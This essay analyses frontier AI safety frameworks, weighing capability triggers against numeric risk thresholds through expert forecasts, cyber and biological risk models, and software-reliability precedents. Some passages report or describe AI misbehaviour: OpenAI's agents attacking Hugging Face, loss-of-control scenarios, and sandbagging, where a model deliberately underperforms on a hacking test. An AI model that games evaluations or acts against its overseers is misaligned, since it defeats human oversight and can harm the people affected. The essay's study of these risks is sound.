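# Capability triggers or risk estimates: the case for simple rules when probabilities are unknown

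## Capability triggers, risk estimates and the argument between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies for the worst things those models might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems or escaping human control. Each policy has to specify in advance when ordinary precautions are no longer enough. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could define those thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, or by other factors. By February 2025 most had chosen what a model can do, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

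A *capability trigger* is a rule, set in advance, that requires named safeguards or a pause once a model shows a specified level of ability, called the *capability threshold*. A *risk estimate* is a stated probability of a harm of a given size over a given period, and a *risk threshold* is the highest estimated risk that a developer or regulator will accept.

Older industries have long used risk thresholds, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collects examples. US aviation authorities limit the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

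### One hazard under both rules

Take a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of science who wants to make a biological weapon and turns to a model for help. The hazard appears among the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026): a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. With the safeguards that Anthropic pairs with it, the if-then rule is roughly this:

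> *If* a model can significantly help a person with a basic technical background to make and use such a weapon, *then* its developer must run filters that catch weapons requests, control who gets exemptions, keep searching for ways around the filters, and guard the model's files against theft. *If* the developer cannot do these things, *then* it must hold the model back.

The second sentence comes from the original version of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

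To apply the rule, the developer runs a capability evaluation, a test or study meant to show whether the model has the ability. One design gives some novices the model and others only the tools they would otherwise use, then compares how well they do. Evaluators call the difference uplift. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation, because a badly prompted model can look weaker than it is. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many people want to make such a weapon. OpenAI followed this pattern in June 2025. As its models approached its own biology threshold, it set out stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls.

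A risk threshold for the same hazard might be:

> No release may add more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability that someone kills a thousand people or more with a biological weapon.

The 0.01% comes from Koessler and colleagues, who use it only to illustrate the risk a company might accept when it releases a model, and who give no period for it. The year and the thousand deaths are added here because a limit needs a period and a size of harm to be usable. If p₀ is the yearly probability of that harm without the release and p₁ the probability with it, the developer may go ahead only when p₁ − p₀ ≤ 0.0001. A model at this limit that stayed on the market for a century would add about one chance in a hundred of that harm.

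Using this notation requires hard choices about the time period and the meaning of p₀. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a year suits the business cycle, but a one-year estimate would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop. And p₀ could describe a world without AI models, with today's models, or with the models that competitors are about to release. If it includes competitors' upcoming models, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to.

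### What capability leaves out

Capability works as a proxy for risk because the danger starts from what the model can do. Much of that ability is dual-use: a model that helps scientists find medicines might help terrorists find toxins. If a model offers a would-be attacker nothing beyond what he already had, it adds nothing to this danger, however many attackers there are. Koessler and colleagues still call capability an imperfect proxy, because harm also depends on the number, means and willingness of malicious actors and on how well society has prepared. A rough formula puts the pieces side by side:

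added yearly risk ≈ N × f × (s₁ − s₀) × d

N is the number of serious attempts a year, which depends on how many people could try and how many want to. f is the share of those attempts that get the model's help despite its safeguards. s₁ − s₀ is uplift, the rise in an attempt's chance of producing a working weapon, and d is the chance that society's defenses fail to stop the attack that follows. The formula holds only when the result is small, and it ignores the possibility that more people will try because the model can help them.

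A capability evaluation measures only one of these terms, uplift, and measures it imperfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that uplift is one percentage point, that one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards, and that defenses fail half the time. With one attempt every five years, the added risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0001 a year, which equals the limit above. With ten attempts a year, it is 0.005, fifty times the limit. A capability trigger treats both cases alike because the model is the same.

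A capability trigger requires safeguards, such as filters, once a model has a given ability. Under a risk threshold, the risk estimate takes safeguards into account, and in the simplest version the developer may choose any mix of measures that brings the estimate below the threshold.

The terms a capability threshold leaves out can make it too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and seldom how likely it was to do so, which can make the thresholds too strict. In the other direction, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release, and a threshold that assumes one attempt every five years would be too lax if there were ten a year.

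### Developers' policies at the end of 2026

Capability thresholds still organize the policies of all three companies, which have meanwhile put more explicit reasoning about risk around them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI derives these thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how a harm would come about. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it commits to withholding such models until it has built sufficient safeguards. In April 2025 it had not yet specified its response to Critical, as a reader pointed out in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

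On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework itself was under revision. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described what the company had added since its own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public.

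Google DeepMind (2025) kept its "critical capability levels" and added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to the assessments around them. In April 2026 it introduced another set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

Anthropic has moved furthest from the plain if-then form. Its February 2026 rewrite and July version keep the capability thresholds but divide the resulting measures into the company's own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It commits to delay only in certain circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. For future models, it has dropped fixed lists of controls as too rigid and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make.

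Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic says these reports quantify risk, but the policy itself calls for analysis and reasoning and sets no maximum acceptable probability.

On 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic declared that it had met one of its capability thresholds. The threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, and one way to meet it is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The policy allows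 this, since the company need only "observe or expect" the doubling. Expectations are useful here because by the time the doubling shows in the data, the research behind it is over. Still, a company that uses a forecast to find a threshold met gives up part of what makes a trigger attractive, and Anthropic had already admitted that it had trouble telling whether its models had passed such thresholds.

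Anthropic looks likely to revise the policy again. It was considering an update in early November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At the end of that month it adopted a rule that depends on neither a capability finding nor a risk estimate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days.

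### The argument for triggers

The defense of capability triggers rests on five premises.

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of severe AI harms well enough to let them govern decisions. Koessler and colleagues list the reasons. There are few past incidents to count, so estimators fall back on modeling and expert judgment, and the harms in question are rare and extreme, some of them perhaps of kinds that nobody has imagined. Companies know their models, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. Theorists speak of *deep uncertainty* when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the situation, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has a different complaint: the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so he rejects the picture of dice with fixed odds. That tells against a single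 number for AI risk in general. It leaves room for an estimate that assumes stated safeguards, and Amodei puts risk assessment requirements first among his principles for legislation.

2. Outsiders can check a capability more easily than a probability. They can rerun a test, or watch the developer run it; nobody can rerun the next ten years. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, questioned 166 experts in autumn 2024, and these generally agreed both that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking. The same experts saw limits in current model evaluations as an obstacle to capability thresholds, so the premise compares two difficult tasks.

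3. A trigger leaves less room for *motivated estimation*, the shading of an estimate, deliberate or not, toward the answer that suits the estimator. A company that must stay under a risk threshold has a reason to produce low numbers, and Koessler and colleagues warn that it can exploit the subjectivity of the process "with an added veneer of plausibility". They also argue that a risk threshold, because the company sets it beforehand, stops it from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Both kinds of rule share that benefit. Any advantage of the trigger has to lie in the measurement that the company compares with the threshold.

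4. A trigger does acceptably well across futures to which nobody can assign probabilities. In the terms of the formula above, the developer need not know N. If attackers are many, the safeguards prevent a disaster; if there are almost none, the price is some delay, some expense and some blocked questions from honest biologists. A policy that holds up in this way across many plausible futures, without being the best in the likeliest one, is a *robust policy*.

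5. When data are scarce, simple rules can do better than estimates. A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information, and ignoring information can help when most of it is noise. If each of the four terms in the formula could be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction. A rule that looks only at uplift escapes three of those errors, at the cost of whatever the other terms would have revealed.

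Developers should tie safeguards to what a model can do, without waiting for a numeric estimate of harm.

Two of the premises, ease of checking and resistance to shading, matter because outsiders have reason to distrust developers, and both would still carry some weight if a company had a good private estimate. Robustness and the success of simple rules would matter even to an honest developer with nobody watching. These last two are in slight tension, because showing that a simple rule beats an estimate requires outcomes to score them against, and there have been no AI catastrophes to provide any.

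Doubt about probabilities supports capability triggers less firmly than it may seem. Someone can think risk estimates are too weak to govern decisions and still want them to inform where a threshold is set, as Koessler and colleagues do when they recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. The defense of capability triggers deals mostly with how to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, and much less with where to set it.

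Critics of this defense reply that anyone who sets a threshold has already judged how likely an ability is to lead to harm and how much risk of that harm is tolerable. Leaving that judgment unstated makes it hard to examine, or to correct if it is wrong.

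## When the probability of a harm cannot be known

The first premise in the defense of capability triggers is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. This can mean quite different things, and the weaker meanings leave a lot of room for estimates.

### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition for advanced AI. The definition assumes that someone can estimate the probability.

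In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word *risk* only for cases where the probability can be known. One of his examples was a champagne maker who can't tell which bottles will burst but knows from long experience what share will, and so can treat breakage as one more cost. Knight used *uncertainty* for situations too unusual to group with enough similar ones to work out such a share. The first epidemic that somebody starts with a chatbot's help would be one of these situations.

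Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently even when the stakes are small. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between $100 if a random ball is red and $100 if it is black, most people take red. Given a choice between $100 for red or yellow and $100 for black or yellow, most take black or yellow, because they know that exactly 60 balls win. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first makes sense only if red is likelier than black, and the second only if black is likelier than red, since yellow wins either way. Ellsberg called what these people were avoiding *ambiguity*, and he thought it depended on the amount and reliability of their information and whether their sources agreed.

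With the urn, everyone knows the three colors and what each pays, and the chance of black must lie between zero and two-thirds. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study of very long-term policy by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, defines deep uncertainty as extending beyond the probabilities to the model of the situation itself. Disagreement is enough to create it, even if each expert is confident in her own model. Warren Walker and colleagues later put deep uncertainty at the top of a scale. At lower levels, people can attach probabilities to possible futures, or at least rank them by likelihood. Deep uncertainty begins where they can list plausible futures but cannot rank them, and at the far end they know only that they do not know.

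The claim about AI harms is strongest when it rests on deep uncertainty, because someone who faces only ambiguity can still estimate a range of probabilities, which is sometimes enough to make a decision.

### Whether anyone who acts can avoid a probability

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, or *credence*, reply that a decision-maker always has one. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). To find someone's credence in a harm, we offer her a choice between $100 if the harm happens next year and $100 if she draws the one red ball from an urn of 1,000. If she prefers to bet on the harm, we remove some of the other balls; if she prefers the urn, we add more. We repeat this until she has no preference. If the urn then holds 400 balls, her credence is one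 in 400, however unsure she felt at the start.

Bayesians add that people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones can lose money as a result. Suppose that one of Ellsberg's choosers holds two tickets, one that pays $100 on black and one that pays $100 on red or yellow. He would pay a dollar to swap the first for a ticket on red, and another dollar to swap the second for a ticket on black or yellow. But both the original pair and the new pair pay $100 whatever the color, so he has spent $2 and gained nothing. He could avoid the loss by considering the two tickets together, though real decisions seldom come in such neat pairs.

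Companies also reveal credences through their decisions, even when they refuse to name a figure. Suppose releasing a model would bring $1 billion of benefits, and the catastrophe its developer worries about would cost $1 trillion. A developer that weighs expected costs against benefits and releases the model has acted as though the release adds less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. If the developer instead used a decision rule that needs no probabilities, its choice would usually still match what some range of credences recommends.

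All this shows that a credence exists, but a credence may not be well founded. One coin has come down heads in about half of a thousand tosses, and nobody has ever tossed another, which may have any bias. A sensible person puts the chance of heads at one-half for both, but she has much less reason to trust that figure for the second coin. If each coin then comes up heads ten times in a row, her figure for the first will hardly change. Her figure for the second will rise to 11/12 if she started out thinking every bias equally likely.

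A poorly supported probability estimate can still settle a decision if it is far enough from the limit. Under the earlier illustrative limit of 0.01 percentage points of added yearly risk, an estimate of one percentage point rules out the release even if it is ten times too high, but an estimate of 0.02 points with the same possible error doesn't settle the decision. So whether anyone knows a probability "well enough" depends on the hazard and on how the possible error in the estimate compares with its distance from the limit.

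### How errors multiply

Estimators usually break a rare harm into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a harm needs five steps, each with about a one in ten chance of succeeding, and experts know each chance to within a factor of 3. The central estimate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. How far off it may be depends on how the five errors are correlated.

If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the total error then grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from one in 8,600 to one in 1.2 million. If all five errors lean the same way, nothing cancels. The factor is 3⁵ = 243, and the range runs from one in 410 to one in 24 million. For a correlation ρ between the errors, the factor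 for n steps is

3^√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

which gives about 70 for five steps and a correlation of one-half. For the bioweapon formula with its four terms, the 81-fold error was the worst case of this kind, and independent errors would bring it down to 9.

Errors with a common cause go in the same direction. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, every step the model helps with will look harder than it is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, expect this failure to dominate every other parameter once estimators include it in their models. The example therefore only partly supports the skeptics. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 12 is usable for many decisions, but whether the estimate in the example is that accurate depends on a correlation that nobody has measured. Failed elicitation would also mislead a developer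 that relied on a capability trigger.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made perhaps the most detailed attempt to estimate AI risks anyway. The method that Murray and his co-authors set out there has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, by combining kinds of attacker, target and method and keeping the plausible and important combinations.
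2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who don't use AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Pick measurable indicators of what a model can do. In practice these are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
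6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this to nine kinds of attack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one, in which a group in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers uses ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. To scale the work up, the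 team had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the spread of the estimates matters more for the argument about triggers. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance of getting through each stage. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the gap may be an artifact, since probabilities cannot exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the experts agreed least about the quantities that a capability evaluation leaves out. This supports the case for triggers, whose defenders would rather not estimate those quantities.

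The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should generally give wider ranges, so Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between distance from the average and width of range. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of ability. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves, which could mean that they were right or only that they were similar.

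The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers for now. It has not checked the models against real incidents. It treats the factors as independent and the defenses as fixed, and it warns that the method probably understates total risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage.

Some critics object to the structure of these models. In the discussion under SaferAI's account, one commenter argued that the models miss considerations that could each change the answer massively, such as attackers flocking to whatever pays and defenders spending more once they are losing money. He would rather ask experts directly how much damage to expect. SaferAI's side replied that experts who answer such a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, but agreed that the fixed picture of attack and defense is probably the biggest drawback of its models. This is close to what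 Lempert and his co-authors meant by deep uncertainty, because the two sides disagree about what belongs in the model, not only about the values of its terms.

The best defense of SaferAI's position is historical. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the Commission rejected part of the findings. But the analysts had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the single catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island, four years after the report, arose from such minor events. An estimate can therefore show which part of a danger deserves attention even when it is too weak to compare with a limit. That justifies making an estimate, but not letting its total decide whether a company may release a model.

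### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Forecasters have far fewer attacks with biological weapons to learn from, so they have to rely on judgment from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the institute's 2025 study, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do.

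The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These experts evidently thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

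Most participants expected that no model would match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. Test scores ought to be easier to forecast than harm, since developers publish them and anyone can follow the trend. An error of about five years in forecasting them is a strong reason to distrust any estimate of risk for a particular year.

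An if-then estimate is not affected by that kind of mistake. The 1.5% forecast assumed that models had passed the test early, so it did not depend on the experts' belief that this was unlikely. A capability trigger is protected in the same way, because it applies whenever the ability appears.

The if-then estimates have problems too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts for the same institute, months after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different respondents, and some in the second may not have known about the test result. Even so, one would expect a higher median if experts really believed that reaching that score raised the risk fivefold.

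The same people also predicted the result of a randomized trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without the models and 27% with them. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without them and 5.2% with them, and the difference was not statistically significant. So experts had underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

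Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A Bayesian could find that reassuring, since a credence that barely changes after a surprising result resembles a credence about the first coin. The small change may also mean that most of these people based their estimates on something other than novices' skill.

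The medians do not show how widely the forecasts differed. In the first round, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The lower figure, which covers every human-caused outbreak, including accidents, is half the illustrative limit for one release, and the higher figure is a hundred times that limit. With answers this far apart, a company that had to stay under a risk threshold could nearly determine whether it passed by choosing whom to ask. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial, so their closer agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

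Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar figures with a different method, a simple model built on historical cases, expert judgment and comparable events. He estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. That estimate also assumes that a study of how such an attack would work in practice gives significant results. The reviewers' median estimates were similar, and uncertainty was high throughout. The agreement among these figures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the field is small and Righetti thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping him run a forecasting survey.

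### Cybercrime, engineered pandemics and loss of control

Estimates of cybercrime risk can be based on past incidents. Security firms and researchers put the damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and victims report attacks all the time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organizations in a month, and a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. If a risk model implies ten times the damage and recorded losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. Attributing changes in losses to AI is harder, as Murray and colleagues concede, because AI models and attack figures are changing at the same time. Still, estimators can improve with practice, so for everyday cybercrime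 the lack of known probabilities reflects the present state of the work more than a permanent limit.

Past incidents are a weaker guide to the probability of larger attacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* modeled malicious, self-spreading programs that destroy data, using WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as precedents. Two cases can show how such an attack unfolds, but they give only a rough idea of how often to expect one.

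Past incidents give little basis for estimating the probability of an engineered pandemic. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound, but the bound is loose. If an event has the same probability every year, and that probability is above roughly 3/n, the chance of n years passing without the event is less than 5%. By this standard, fifty years without a deliberate epidemic that killed 100,000 people would rule out a yearly risk above about 6%, which is 20 times the experts' median of 0.3%. Ruling out a risk above the illustrative limit of 0.01% would take 30,000 years without such an epidemic. The record also comes from a world in which would-be attackers had no capable AI to help them, so it bounds only the risk before such help was available.

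Forecasters can still reduce the uncertainty by studying failed weapons programs and running trials with novices. Taken at face value, the 2025 study's estimates show a rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, which is 120 times the limit of 0.01 percentage points. Someone who accepts these estimates has enough reason to demand safeguards, even if the estimates are many times too high, but someone who starts from the bottom quarter of the later survey does not. The skeptics are therefore right that no single number can govern decisions about this hazard, but a developer would be foolish to ignore the numbers altogether.

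There is nothing on which to base an estimate of the probability of loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. Murray and his co-authors note that such scenarios have no baseline, since there is no risk of losing control of AI in a world without it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI systems did serious damage that nobody wanted. More such cases would give a rate for incidents of that size, but not for how often one might grow into a catastrophe that people could no longer stop, because that has never happened. Experts also disagree about the steps that would lead to such a catastrophe, so they have no common list of factors to multiply.

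In the 2025 methodology paper, the SaferAI team believed that its method would also work for loss of control, but had not yet tested this. When the commenter later objected that the situation is very different from nuclear power, SaferAI agreed and wrote that, for loss of control, the team was pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature."

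## Whether outsiders can check a capability more easily than a probability

Suppose a developer publishes an estimate that releasing its model adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic. A regulator who doubts the estimate can redo the arithmetic, question the assumptions and consult her own experts, but to compare it with actual outcomes she has to wait. Premise 2 in the defense of capability triggers depends on how long she would have to wait and on whether she could learn more by testing the model itself.

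### Waiting for a rare event

If a harm has the same probability p every year, whatever happened in earlier years, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance has fallen to 1 − C, the regulator can say with confidence C that the yearly probability is below p. For small p, this takes about

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

years without an event. At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is about 3, which gives the 30,000 years already mentioned for a limit of one in 10,000. Settling for 80% confidence still leaves 16,000 years. An epidemic in the first few years would count heavily against a limit that low, so the record could refute it quickly, but could not confirm it in any useful time.

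The developer's actual claim is harder still to check because it is about an increase in risk. Even if everyone knew that the risk before the release was exactly 0.3% a year, the experts' median, it would take roughly 800,000 years of records to have a 50% chance of distinguishing an increase of 0.01 percentage points from ordinary variation.

Engineers who write aircraft software met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it sounds: a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to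 test a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed once would take 1.1 million years on average. Ten copies would take 114,000 years and 10,000 copies 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli also looked at the shortcuts. One is to fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. For the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and receives an input every second, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they do not fail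 independently, it could be as high as one in a hundred. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everybody. An AI developer who multiplies the chance of an attacker getting past its filters by the chance of getting past a DNA seller's checks also assumes independence, but an attacker skilled enough to do one is likelier to manage the other.

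Testing faster than real time sometimes works. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they need only 16 days to reach the same one-in-a-billion standard. But nobody can measure the risk of an epidemic from a new model this way, because that would require running many copies of the world with the model in it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. Someone who starts with no view about a program and sees it run without failure for a certain time should give even odds that it will run for as long again. She would need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting a billion more. If she can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million afterward, she must more or less have expected a million before she began. Forecasts of a rare catastrophe have the same problem. Years without a catastrophe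 hardly change the forecast, so it reflects almost entirely what the forecaster believed at the start.

The standard for airborne software set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods could not support the necessary confidence, and prescribed good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a very low failure probability was still required, and that regulators, unable to prove it, had adopted another method that was also insufficient. Critics could make the same objection to capability triggers.

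Some people cited Littlewood and Strigini's argument in defense of the aviation standard. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected this use of it. They held that probabilities are the natural way to argue about uncertainty, and that it is "a benefit, not a defect" if a probabilistic argument reveals weak grounds for confidence. So the difficulty of checking a small probability is not enough reason to use a capability test, which must also be checkable and relevant to the danger.

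### Fifty failed attempts

Now suppose the regulator has access to the model. She gives it a task that a dangerous model could do, such as breaking into a mock company network, and it fails 50 times out of 50. If q is the model's chance of success on each try, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − q)⁵⁰, which is 5% when q is about 5.8%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 5.8% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time, she would need about 300 failures in a row.

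The formula is the same as for epidemics. Defenders of triggers are right that capabilities are easier to check, but only because the trials take hours instead of years and a second evaluator can repeat them. Even so, if a model's true success rate is at the 5.8% bound, an attacker who can also try 50 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators need a far lower bound where failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

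The regulator's result also applies only to that task, with those prompts and tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their best example is a benchmark that asked models to exploit buffer overflows, a common memory flaw in programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and methods, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. No confidence interval around the first score would have come near 71%, because an interval accounts only for chance variation and the improvement came from better testing methods.

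One failure can show that a program falls short of its reliability target, just as one success can show that a model has a dangerous ability. A run of tests without such a result doesn't prove safety in either case. Outsiders can therefore check the claim that a model is dangerous much more easily than the claim that it is not, and a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards is claiming that it is not dangerous.

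For misuse, evaluators can narrow the gap with hard work, because they only have to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could do. They can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work against amateurs in principle, although they doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met the standard. It is much less likely to work against a government's experts, and the advantage disappears if somebody steals the model's files or the developer publishes them.

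In a loss-of-control scenario, there is no human attacker whose skill testers can try to exceed. An AI system acting on its own might use abilities that its testers never found, and it might hide abilities from them. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognizes a test of its hacking skills and deliberately does badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Training a model on the task can expose sandbagging when people have examples to train it on, but not when the ability exceeds what people can do.

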